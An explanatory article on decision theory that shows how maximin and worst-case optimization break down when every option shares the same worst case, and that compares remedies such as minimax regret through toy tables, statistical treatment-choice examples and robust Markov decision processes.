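# Worst-case optimization when no action can change the worst case

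## How a worst case that no action can change disables worst-case choice

Worst-case optimization is a method of choosing when the result of each option depends on facts the chooser does not know. The chooser finds the worst result each option could have and takes the option whose worst result is best. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, or minimax when they count losses instead of gains. Engineers build it into planners, controllers and learning systems because it needs no probabilities and guarantees that, whatever the facts turn out to be, the result will be no worse than a figure computed in advance.

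If the worst possibility is a disaster that ends equally badly whatever anyone does, every option has the same worst result. Comparing worst results then gives no reason to prefer one option to another.

### Agents, models and adversaries

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot, a piece of trading software or a firm. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by the states the agent can be in, the actions, the reward for each step, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a distribution over starting states. The agent's return is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount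 factor below 1. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest return.

Grand-Clément describes a designer who must estimate the transition probabilities by averaging a finite record of past transitions. The return depends on the probabilities in a complicated way, so the best policy for the estimates may do badly under slightly different probabilities. The designer therefore looks for a policy that performs well across a set of plausible models, called the uncertainty set. This set might include every model whose probabilities all lie within some small distance of the estimates. An MDP with an uncertainty set is a robust MDP, and its standard solution is the policy whose lowest return over the set is highest.

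Researchers often picture worst-case optimization as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the element of the uncertainty set that hurts that policy most. The idea is already in the title of Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study of criteria for such games. The adversary is usually a fiction. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone in uncertain wind, where the planner treats the wind as though it responded to the drone's policy, which it does not. Designers accept this fiction because it lets them guarantee worst-case performance.

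### The meteor table

U(p, s) is the payoff of policy p when the state of the world is s. A "state" here is a complete way the world might be, so in a robust MDP each model in the uncertainty set is one s. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines maximin as selecting the policy p whose minimum U(p, s) over all s is largest.

Now suppose that every policy gets the same payoff c in some state s*, and that no policy gets less than c in any state. Each policy's minimum payoff is then exactly c, because it gets c in s* and never gets less. Maximin therefore ranks all the policies equally, however much their payoffs differ in other states. The second condition is needed because if one policy could get less than c in some other state, maximin would exclude it and only the others would tie.

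Suppose an agent must choose between working, waiting and gambling without knowing whether the day will be ordinary or a meteor will strike. The table shows three versions of this problem, each combining the same ordinary day with a different meteor column.

| Action | Ordinary day | Meteor, version 1 | Meteor, version 2 | Meteor, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
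| Gamble | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In version 1 all three actions have a worst case of 0, so maximin cannot choose among them. The agent's choice will depend on something incidental, such as the order in which its software lists the actions, and it may gamble for 2 when it could have worked for 10. A learning system scored by its worst case would have the same problem, since every policy scores 0 and no change of behaviour improves the score.

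In version 2, waiting scores 0.1 if the meteor hits. The worst cases are now 0, 0.1 and 0, so the agent must wait, giving up 6 points on an ordinary day to gain 0.1 on the day of the meteor. In version 3, Gamble gets the 0.1 instead, so the agent must gamble. These are near-ties, in which a trivial difference between the worst cases decides the choice. Both agents follow the same rule, though an onlooker would call the first paralysed and the second reckless. In a real system, the 0.1 could come from a rounding error or an overlooked detail of the model. A criterion is degenerate if it ranks all options as equal or ranks them only by differences that hardly matter.

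The meteor is a toy example, but the same pattern appears in problems without a catastrophe. Abate and colleagues construct a robust MDP with two states. The agent starts in the first, where the reward is 0, and tries to reach the second, where the reward is 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The second action is twice as likely to succeed whenever ξ is above 0. But at ξ = 0 neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and counts as optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, their equations give a return of about 6.2 for always taking the better action and 4.5 for always taking the worse one.

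Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, find the same thing in a pricing problem. A firm with a unit cost of 1 sets a price of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a single customer, who will pay at most 4, and does not know what its one rival will charge. If the rival gives the product away, the firm earns nothing at any price from 1 to 4. Those four prices therefore tie under maximin, which excludes only the price of 0, at which the firm can lose money.

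### Why breaking ties is not enough

An obvious remedy is to keep maximin and add a rule for ties. One candidate is to reject dominated options. An option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Manski reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance. Among the policies that are optimal in the worst case, Abate and colleagues keep only those that no other policy dominates. In version 1 of the meteor table, this rule correctly leaves only Work.

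It does nothing for versions 2 and 3. Once waiting is worth 0.1 under the meteor, Work no longer dominates Wait, and Wait is the only maximin action, so there is no tie to break. Leximin, which compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst are equal and continues up the list, has the same limit. An appendix to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), a paper on training agents in automatically generated environments, gives an example with three states. The first action yields −100, −90 and −90, the second yields −100, −2 and 0, and the third yields −101, −1 and −1. Maximin is indifferent between the first two, while leximin correctly prefers the second. But both rules rank the third action below the first, which does 89 points worse in two of the three states, because the third action's worst case is one point lower.

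### Regret and two other repairs

A more thorough remedy is for the agent to compare options by their regret. An option's regret in a given state is how much worse it does than the best option for that state. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest.

On the ordinary day the best payoff is 10, so Work has a regret of 0, Wait 6 and Gamble 8. Under the meteor in version 1, every option pays 0, so all regrets are 0. The largest regrets are therefore 0, 6 and 8, and Work wins. In version 2 the best payoff under the meteor is 0.1, from Wait, so Work and Gamble each have a regret of 0.1 and Wait has 0. The largest regrets become 0.1, 6 and 8, and Work wins again. Version 3 gives the same three numbers. The 0.1 still enters the calculation, but it is now compared with regrets of 6 and 8.

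Regret works here because the subtraction removes whatever a state gives to all actions alike. If every action scored −1,000 instead of 0 when the meteor hits, no regret in the table would change. Puppe and Schlag state this property as an axiom about inevitable risk, which says that mixing in a risk the choice cannot influence should not change the ranking of the options. The axiom is part of their characterization of minimax regret. Their characterization of maximin uses a weaker version that covers only risks that are the same in every state. In the pricing problem, minimax regret selects a price of 3, whose largest regret is one half.

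Manski's example is a choice between two treatments, A and B, where the evidence confines the average benefit of each to an interval. Maximin compares only the lower ends of the intervals. If these are equal, it does not rank the treatments, but minimax regret favours the one with the higher upper end.

One drawback of this repair is that an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. Add to version 2 a fourth action, Dig, that pays 0 on an ordinary day and 7 under the meteor. The largest regrets are now 7 for Work, 6.9 for Wait, 8 for Gamble and 10 for Dig, so the agent should wait, by a margin of 0.1. Nobody would choose Dig, but adding it gives every other action a large regret under the meteor, and the same trivial difference as before again decides between Work and Wait. Minimizing the largest regret removes the degeneracy when no available action helps much in the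 bad state, but it can fail when some action helps a great deal there and pays too little otherwise to be worth choosing.

Two other repairs recur in the literature. A baseline-relative criterion maximizes the worst-case gain over a fixed reference policy instead of the worst-case outcome, so a state where every policy does equally badly has a gain of zero. A conditional criterion requires a worst-case guarantee only in states that meet some condition, such as success being possible.

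Milnor gave a list of axioms that single out maximin, which is an argument against conditional criteria, the rules that leave out the bad states. Puppe and Schlag show that his proof assumes the same payoffs can occur in every state. If every payoff in the bad states is lower than every payoff in the good ones, a rule that ranks options by their worst result in the good states alone also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms. In their example, one act pays 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good state, and another pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second act because its worst payoff is 1 rather than 0, while the alternative rule selects the first because 20 is more than 10. Since both rules satisfy the axioms, the result removes Milnor's argument against conditional criteria but does not show that they are right.

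### Ordinary overcaution is a different complaint

The meteor raises a different problem from the long-standing criticism that maximin is too cautious. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody can say how likely any of these is. Maximin selects B. Someone who learned that the bullet was extremely improbable might call that overcautious, but choosing B does rule out being shot. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the worst case under one option is much worse than under the other and little is lost by avoiding it. An uncontrollable catastrophe does not meet the first condition, because the worst case is the same under every option.

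The two complaints also call for different treatment. If a drone is too cautious, its designer can make it slightly less so by shrinking the uncertainty set a little to leave out the most violent winds. Shrinking the set doesn't help with the meteor until the set excludes the meteor. Minimax regret still selects the cautious action when caution is justified. If the meteor is replaced by a storm in which Work yields −50, Wait 3 and Gamble −80, minimax regret and maximin both select Wait.

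*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) supplies some experimental evidence on overcaution.

In this kind of training, developers optimize a model against a learned stand-in for human preferences and are uncertain where the stand-in is wrong. In that paper's experiments, training for worst-case value was systematically over-pessimistic, while training for worst-case regret did more than the tested alternatives to stop the model from exploiting the stand-in's errors. These results support using regret to correct excess caution, but the experiments did not test the case where every action has exactly the same worst case.

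The line between the two complaints is blurry. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines finding a discarded plastic bag in a park. A companion offers the finder a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials in green ink, in which case the finder owes a penny. Maximin requires the finder to refuse, because the worst case is a penny worse if they accept. The two worst cases are nearly tied, and neither is a catastrophe.

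### Expected utility and the meteor

An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If the meteor has the same probability m for every action, the three actions in version 1 have expected utilities of 10(1 − m), 4(1 − m) and 2(1 − m), so Work is best for every m below 1. In version 2, Work is still better than Wait unless m exceeds about 98 percent.

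The general principle is Savage's postulate P2. *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* states that if two acts differ only in some states, those states should determine the preference between them. In version 1, all three actions have the same outcome if the meteor hits, so the meteor should not influence the choice. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, list P2 among the conditions that every expected-utility maximizer satisfies. They also note that maxmin expected utility, which takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions, can violate the strict form of dominance, as the exact tie does here.

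Schwarz would use expected utility instead of a worst-case rule. He doubts that an agent is ever truly unable to assign probabilities, and he thinks the rules for deciding without them are all terrible. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that regulators facing a new technology or an early pandemic may have no sound basis for assigning a probability. The agent in the meteor table doesn't need a precise probability, because the ranking in version 1 is the same for every probability of the meteor below 1. The agent could also keep a worst-case rule over probabilities, provided that its uncertainty set caps the chance of the meteor below 1. With a cap of one half, the worst-case expected payoffs in version 1 are 5, 2 and 1, so the agent works. If the set also includes certainty that the meteor will strike, all three payoffs fall to 0 and the actions tie again.

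## The statistician whose worst-case rule ignores the data

Abraham Wald, who developed a general theory of acting on data, brought worst-case choice into statistics. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without knowing what proportion is defective. Checking every item would cost too much, so the inspector examines a sample. In Wald's theory, the inspector chooses a "statistical decision function", a plan that assigns a decision to every possible sample result. One such plan is to check 20 items and accept the batch if at most one is defective. In this report's terms, the plan is a policy and the possible samples are its situations.

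Because samples vary by chance, Wald scored a policy in each state by its average loss over the samples that state could produce. As Manski and Tetenov (2023) summarize the procedure in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, the statistician lists the states considered possible, discards every policy that another dominates, and then applies some criterion to the rest. For a statistician with no probability distribution over the states, Wald suggested applying minimax to the average losses.

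Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and called Wald's minimax criterion "ultrapessimistic". Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes him as saying that it can imply that "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as though in complete ignorance. Savage thought the problem was Wald's definition of loss. Wald defined loss as negative expected income, so a state could bring a large loss whatever the statistician did. Savage defined it as regret, so in every state at least one act has a loss of zero. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, argues that confusing the two meanings leads people to believe, wrongly, that minimax is ultrapessimistic or that it assumes a malevolent Nature.

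### A trial that cannot change the decision

Savage did not work out his objection in the 1951 review, but it can be checked in detail in a problem that Manski (2004) studied in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*. A planner must choose between a standard treatment and an innovation for a population of patients. Long experience has shown that the standard treatment cures a fraction α of them. The innovation cures an unknown fraction β, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the planner has data from a randomized trial of it.

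Let q(β) be the probability that a given policy adopts the innovation when its true cure rate is β. This probability depends on β because the trial results do. The policy's expected cure rate is then

α + (β − α) × q(β).

A policy that never adopts has q(β) = 0 and an expected cure rate of α in every state. Any other policy has some chance of adopting after at least one trial result. If β lies between 0 and α, every trial result has some chance of occurring, so q(β) is above 0 and the expected cure rate is below α. Every policy that ever adopts therefore has a lower worst case than never adopting, so maximin selects never adopting, whatever the trial's size or outcome. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, call such a policy a no-data rule.

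Suppose the standard treatment cures 50 percent of patients and nine people receive the innovation in the trial. The table compares five policies by their lowest expected cure rate and their largest regret over all values of β.

| Policy | Lowest expected cure rate (%) | Largest regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 50 | 50 |
| Adopt if all 9 recover | 49.996 | 26.9 |
| Adopt if 8 or 9 recover | 49.95 | 17.6 |
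| Adopt if 5 or more recover | 47.3 | 2.7 |
| Always adopt | 0 | 50 |

The first two rows are nearly tied. A planner who adopts the innovation only when all nine patients recover risks, at worst, about 4 fewer cures per 100,000 patients. To avoid that risk, maximin requires the planner to reject an innovation that might cure everyone, and so possibly forgo 50,000 cures per 100,000. The disproportion grows with more data. If the planner required 20 recoveries out of 20, the largest possible loss would be less than one cure per 100 million patients, and maximin would still require the standard treatment.

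If the planner knows neither cure rate, all policies tie exactly under maximin, because both treatments might cure nobody and every policy would then have an expected cure rate of 0. This is the first version of the meteor table, with the trial added. Under maximin, giving patients the treatment that did worse in the trial is as good as giving them the one that did better. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe this as the typical result when both options are unknown and can be arbitrarily bad. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) likewise calls maximin "often uninformative" because every policy satisfies it.

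Dominance rules out some of the tied policies. In a trial with equal groups, choosing the better performer is at least as likely to be right in every state as choosing the worse performer, so it dominates. But giving the first treatment whatever the trial shows is not dominated, because no policy does better in the states where the first treatment is superior.

### When even unlimited data leave the answer open

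In Manski's problem, a large enough trial would reveal which treatment is better. Often, though, no amount of the available kind of data could show which option is better. For example, a government might consider a programme that other countries have tried, but its effect at home could differ from its effect abroad. Economists call such an effect partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow it to a range.

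Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under a general condition, maximin ignores the data in problems of this sort. Let W(0, θ) be the welfare from keeping the status quo in state θ, and W(1, θ) the welfare from the new programme. The condition is that W(0, θ) ≥ W(1, θ) in at least one state, and that the lowest value of W(0, θ) over all such states equals its lowest value over all states. In other words, the status quo's worst case is no better when we consider only the states in which keeping it is the right choice.

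In a state where the status quo is the better option, no policy can achieve more than W(0, θ), since every policy's result is an average of W(0, θ) and W(1, θ). No policy's worst case can therefore exceed the lowest W(0, θ) among those states. Under the condition, never adopting the programme reaches that limit, so it is a maximin policy. In Manski's trial, the status quo cures the same fraction in every state, so the condition holds.

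The condition can fail, for example if a strain of a disease might resist the old drug but not the new one. The status quo then has its worst result in a state where the planner ought to switch, so never switching may no longer be the maximin policy. Maximin can also select the same policy as minimax regret. Savage describes two people who must jointly bet on which side won a large election. One is certain that the vote was 55 to 45 in favour, and the other that it was 55 to 45 against. If they may first examine 1,001 ballots, the minimax policy is to bet with the majority of the sample, which cuts the largest probability of losing from one half to about 0.0008. Manski notes that maximin and minimax regret are equivalent when the best achievable result is the same in every state, and here it is a won bet in both.

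Partial identification also prevents dominance from narrowing the choice of policy. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no policy dominates any other when the data are normally distributed and can leave open whether the programme is good or bad. Changing a policy to adopt more often after certain results improves outcomes if the programme is good and worsens them if it is bad, and the same data could come from either state. Dominance therefore does not rule out even a policy that adopts the programme after discouraging results and refuses it after encouraging ones. Without partial identification, a planner with a single normally distributed estimate of the programme's effect can discard every policy except those that adopt when the estimate exceeds some threshold.

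### What minimax regret does with the same data

In a choice between two treatments, a policy's regret in a given state is the probability that it picks the worse treatment multiplied by the difference in cure rates. In the nine-patient trial, the policy of adopting when at least five patients recover has its largest regret when β is about 38 or 62 percent. At 38 percent, the policy adopts by mistake about 23 percent of the time, and each mistake lowers the cure rate by 12 percentage points, which gives the 2.7 in the table.

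No policy has a smaller maximum regret than following the majority. If β were equally likely to be 38 or 62 percent, following the majority would be the best response to the trial, and its expected regret would be 2.7 points. Any other policy must therefore have a regret of at least 2.7 points in one of the two states. With 99 patients instead of nine, the majority policy's maximum regret falls below one point, while that of never adopting remains 50.

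Similar results hold when both cure rates are unknown. Manski reports that in trials of moderate size with equal groups, choosing the treatment with the higher observed average exactly or approximately minimizes the largest regret. Across a wide range of sample sizes and designs, this policy also came much closer to the best achievable result than common significance tests did. Under such a test, doctors keep the standard treatment unless the innovation does so well in the trial that chance is an unlikely explanation. In the nine-patient trial, the test requires eight recoveries at the usual 5 percent level. Its largest regret, 17.6 points, comes from rejecting good innovations.

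Outside randomized trials, minimax regret may select the treatment with the worse observed average. Manski discusses records of young male offenders in Utah, where judges had confined 11 percent and sentenced the rest without confinement. In the next two years, 23 percent of the confined group and 41 percent of the other group committed no new offence. Judges did not assign sentences at random, so the records do not show how either group would have fared under the other sentence. If the unobserved success rates could be anything from 0 to 1, the largest regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one, so minimax regret selects confinement.

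Maximin selects the opposite policy here, and it does use the records. Judges confined 11 percent of offenders and 23 percent of those succeeded, so confinement is sure to succeed for only about 3 percent of all offenders. The other sentence is sure to succeed for about 36 percent. The calculation treats the recorded rates as exact, which rules out every state in which fewer than 36 percent of offenders would succeed without confinement. A trial sample makes some cure rates improbable but doesn't rule them out, so the worst case over the possible rates doesn't change. Minimax regret selects confinement because judges had tried it on so few people that its overall success rate could still be as high as 92 percent.

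Minimizing the largest regret can also fail to single out one policy. In the example of the programme tried abroad, Montiel Olea and colleagues assume that effects in two countries can differ by no more than a fixed multiple of how unlike the countries are. An official who follows maximin never adopts the programme. If its effect could differ from the effect in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, infinitely many policies minimize the largest regret. One gives the programme to everyone after a high estimate, to no one after a low one, and in between to a randomly chosen share of the population that rises with the estimate. Another sets the share using a smooth curve. Two officials with the same data and the same criterion could therefore treat different shares of the population.

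### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an undesirable option can change which of the other options minimizes the largest regret. In version 2 of the meteor table, adding Dig changed the minimax-regret choice from Work to Wait. Maximin selects Wait there with or without Dig.

Chernoff considered this a very serious defect because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice. Manski replies that Chernoff defended the axiom only by his own intuition, and that what matters is whether violating it reduces welfare. When a single policy minimizes the largest regret, no other policy dominates it, and when several do, at least one of them is generally undominated. Manski also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that such axioms alone are not enough to determine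 whether a criterion is sound.

The reply works well for randomized trials, where dominance eliminates many bad policies. It is weaker under partial identification, where Montiel Olea and colleagues' theorem shows that every policy is undominated, even absurd ones. A defender of regret can still say that Dig is relevant because, if the meteor strikes, an agent that works falls 7 points short of the best achievable result when Dig is available and only 0.1 short when it isn't. That defence assumes that the best achievable result is the right standard of comparison, which Chernoff questioned.

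### Can regret ignore data too?

Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputes Savage's claim that minimax regret is not ultrapessimistic. He gives an example in which minimax regret ignores relevant evidence and maximin does not. He also proves that for any decision between two final acts with at least three possible states, the minimax policy will ignore some experiment, whether the payoffs are incomes or regrets.

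For example, suppose treatment A cures 10 percentage points more patients than B if they have strain 1, 10 points fewer if they have strain 2, and 1 point more if they have strain 3. A planner who minimizes the largest regret gives each treatment to a random half of the patients, which makes the largest regret 5 points. A laboratory test that detects only strain 3 would lower regret only under that strain, where it was already just half a point. The largest regret would still be 5 points, so the planner would pay nothing for the test.

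Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, answers that regret is still less vulnerable than maximin. Someone who minimizes regret would always pay for some conceivable experiment, such as a test that distinguishes strain 1 from strain 2, while someone who uses maximin may value no experiment at all. If a fourth strain might make both treatments fail completely, even a perfect test would leave the worst case at zero cures. Sadler adds that an agent who maximizes expected utility will also refuse to pay for some relevant experiments, so such a refusal does not by itself discredit a criterion.

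The disagreement is partly about which problems matter. Parmigiani proved that an experiment of the troublesome kind exists, but not how often a statistician would meet one. Montiel Olea and colleagues think that in realistic decision problems ultrapessimism is more of a concern for maximin than for minimax regret, and the randomized trials support them. But Manski describes a realistic exception found by the econometrician Jörg Stoye. Suppose patients differ in some continuous characteristic, such as an exact blood measurement, and the planner assumes nothing about how the treatment's effect varies with it. No trial participant exactly matches a future patient, so the trial places no limit on that patient's response. Minimax regret then ignores the trial completely, as does maximizing expected welfare under a certain worst-case prior. The remedy in both cases is to assume that similar patients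 respond similarly.

### Computing a regret policy

Even a planner who accepts minimax regret may be unable to find the minimax-regret policy. Guggenberger and Huang note that exact solutions exist for very few problems, typically ones with equal groups or other restrictive assumptions. Searching through every policy is infeasible, because a trial with 300 patients per treatment and success-or-failure outcomes has about 10^13,637 policies, even after they use symmetry to reduce the number.

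Their method is a variant of fictitious play, which the mathematician Julia Robinson analysed in 1951. A simulated planner and a simulated Nature take turns, each choosing the best response to the average of the other's past choices. Nature's past choices form a probability distribution over the states, so the planner's best response is easy to compute with Bayes' rule. Nature's best response requires a search over a grid of possible cure rates. Over the rounds, the maximum regret of the planner's average policy approaches the smallest achievable on the grid, and the program computes a bound on the remaining error after each round.

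In the trial with 300 patients per treatment, 2,000 rounds took 51 minutes on a desktop computer. The resulting policy had a largest regret of 0.006939, against a known exact value of 0.006940. The method also handles groups of unequal size and comparisons of several innovations with a status quo, for which no general formula is known. Its main computational burden is the search for Nature's response, which grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, such as the cure rates of additional treatments.

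## A planner that may be thrown into the worst state at any step

Unlike Wald's inspector, who makes one decision from one sample, a delivery robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and a pessimistic designer can imagine a disaster after each one. If the disaster is equally likely whatever the robot does, worst-case planning can still rank the robot's actions, which it could not do in the first version of the meteor table. But each possible disaster makes later rewards count for less, so the robot becomes short-sighted.

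In an MDP, a "state" is a situation the agent can be in, such as a position on a map, whereas in the meteor table it was a complete way the world might be.

### Remembering only the worst outcome

An early example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, for every state and action. When the action earns a reward r and leads to state s′, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Each experience moves the estimate only a little, so it settles near an average.

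Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with the worst case. Heger worked with costs, but in terms of rewards the agent starts with high estimates and updates them by the rule

Q(s, a) ← min{Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′)}.

Under this rule an estimate can never rise, so a single bad outcome lowers it permanently, even if that outcome happens only once in a million tries.

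Suppose every action in every state has some small chance of sending the agent to the worst state, whose value is m. With enough experience, Q(s, a) becomes r(s, a) + γm for every state and action. The second term is always the same, so the agent takes whichever action has the largest immediate reward. It would choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1,000 one step later.

Gaskett (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning under Circumstances Beyond Its Control*, found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett's alternative moves the estimate towards

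r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)],

where β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the degree of pessimism. The minimum here is over the agent's own next actions, as though it might blunder, so it depends on where the agent is. At the edge of a cliff the worst next action is fatal, while ten metres inland it is harmless. The pessimistic term therefore gives the agent a reason to stay away from the edge.

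### The robust Bellman equation

Two papers of 2005, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed a more moderate worst case, in which the adversary may choose only from an uncertainty set. Let P(s, a) be the set of next-state probabilities it may choose from after action a in state s. The best worst-case return v(s) then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

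v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′)].

The sum is the average value of the next state under p. A computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess at v and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which brings the guess closer to the answer each time.

This step-by-step calculation works because the adversary chooses independently for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, note that solving robust MDPs is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves all of them efficiently. Rectangularity makes them tractable. A weaker version requires the adversary to fix the probabilities for a state before seeing which action the agent takes there.

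Rectangularity also lets the adversary combine conditions that would not occur together in nature. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) plans routes for an underwater glider that will set out at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. It uses 12 forecasts of the ocean currents, one for each hour, and each forecast describes currents that occur together across the map. With a rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst current for each square separately, such as the 7 am current in one square and the 3 pm current in the next. The planner then prepares for a journey against the current all the way, even if no forecast contains one.

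### When the adversary can send the agent anywhere

R-contamination is one of the simplest rectangular uncertainty sets. At each step, the next state follows the estimated probabilities p̄ with probability 1 − R. With probability R, the adversary sends the agent wherever it likes. It always picks the state with the lowest value, so the robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ p̄(s′) v(s′)] + γR min v.

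The last term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect the choice. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same as in an MDP with no adversary and a discount factor of γ(1 − R).

To see why, let u be the solution of that ordinary MDP. Adding the same constant k to every value of u changes every action's score by the same amount, so the best actions stay the same. Substituting v = u + k into the equation above shows that it holds if k = γR min u / (1 − γ).

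The table shows the effect on an agent with a discount factor of 0.99. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The last column gives the present value of a reward of 3 received after 20 steps.

| R | Discount factor γ(1 − R) | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of 3 after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 | 2.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 | 2.01 |
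| 0.05 | 0.941 | 17 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without contamination, the agent prefers the later reward of 3 to a reward of 1 now. At R = 0.1, it takes the immediate reward and would wait only if the later reward exceeded 10. The last row shows Heger's agent in a world where any action might lead to the worst state.

This short-sightedness doesn't bring the agent any protection. For example, one of two paths along a ravine might have a railing. The estimated model contains no falls, and the designer chose a contamination set in case the estimates were wrong. But the adversary puts the agent at the bottom of the ravine with probability R on either path, so the railing doesn't raise the value the agent assigns to its path. The agent still avoids dangers that the estimated model predicts if they are close enough in time, but an agent planning without an adversary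 would avoid them too.

Making the disaster worse does not help either. Suppose the lowest value of u is 0, and the designer adds a pit with a value of −1,000 that the agent never enters under the estimated probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the constant k falls from 0 to −9,900. The guaranteed return falls by 9,900 in every state the agent could already be in, and its best action there does not change. Since the actions are not tied, a tie-breaking rule such as the dominance test of Abate and colleagues does not apply.

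This short-sightedness would make sense if the agent really had a 10 percent chance of landing in the worst state at every step, because it should then collect its rewards early. But designers usually use uncertainty sets to allow for errors in their estimates. An error in the estimated effect of one action rarely sends the agent to the worst state, and there is little reason to expect it to do so with the same probability after every action.

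Wang and colleagues therefore consider R-contamination very limited compared with other uncertainty sets. An experiment with a simulated racing car gives some evidence in favour of R-contamination. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained a car to cover as much track as possible under constraints on driving slowly and driving near the edge. They used a discount factor of 0.95 for the baseline and 0.925 and 0.90 for two robust versions, which cut the effective horizon from 20 steps to about 13 and 10. They then changed the car's power, inertia, braking and steering, and scored all the policies with the original discount factor. The policies with shorter horizons met more of the constraints, and under some changes to the steering they also scored better on the main objective.

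These results, averaged over three random seeds, are compatible with the theorem, since the adversary only shortened the horizon. A shorter horizon apparently helped on this task, possibly because model errors accumulate over many steps, so an agent that looks less far ahead relies less on bad predictions. A shorter horizon could do harm where safety takes long preparation, for example if a vehicle must save fuel for the return journey.

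### Total-variation sets

A more discriminating uncertainty set limits how much probability the adversary may move. For example, the set may contain every distribution within total-variation distance ρ of the estimate, where the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The adversary can then move up to ρ of probability from some next states to others. It does the most damage by moving probability from the best next states to the worst state.

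The fraction of an action's value that a total-variation adversary can remove depends on the action. Suppose the worst state is worth 0 and ρ and R are both 0.1. Action A always leads to a state worth 10. Action B leads to a state worth 60 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 5 otherwise, for an average of 10.5. Under R-contamination, both averages shrink by a tenth, to 9 for A and 9.45 for B, so the agent still picks B. Under total variation, A is again worth 9, but the adversary can remove all of B's chance of reaching the state worth 60, which reduces B's value to 4.5, so the agent picks A. This protection is useful because B is better only if a rare event is as likely as the designer estimated.

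Total variation does not remove the short-sightedness, however. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that, when the lowest value is 0, the worst case over the total-variation set equals 1 − ρ times the worst case over a smaller set, in which no probability may be more than 1/(1 − ρ) times its estimate. For action B, the probability of the state worth 5 can rise from 0.9 to 1, so the worst case over the smaller set is 5, and 0.9 × 5 gives the 4.5 found above.

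If the lowest value is not 0, one can subtract it from all the values, apply the identity and add it back. The Bellman equation then has an extra term, γρ min v, which is the same for every action, like the last term under R-contamination. A total-variation planner thus has both the reduced discount factor γ(1 − ρ) and an adversary whose damage depends on the action.

Lu and colleagues also show that if each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the worst-case returns from any two states differ by at most 1/ρ, however long the task lasts. With ρ = 0.1, that gap is at most 10, even in a task of a million steps. A larger ρ also reduces the amount of training data an agent needs to find a nearly optimal worst-case policy. At ρ = 1, the set contains every possible model, so the agent needs no data. Similarly, no result could have changed the statistician's decision in Manski's trial.

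### Disasters that training never shows
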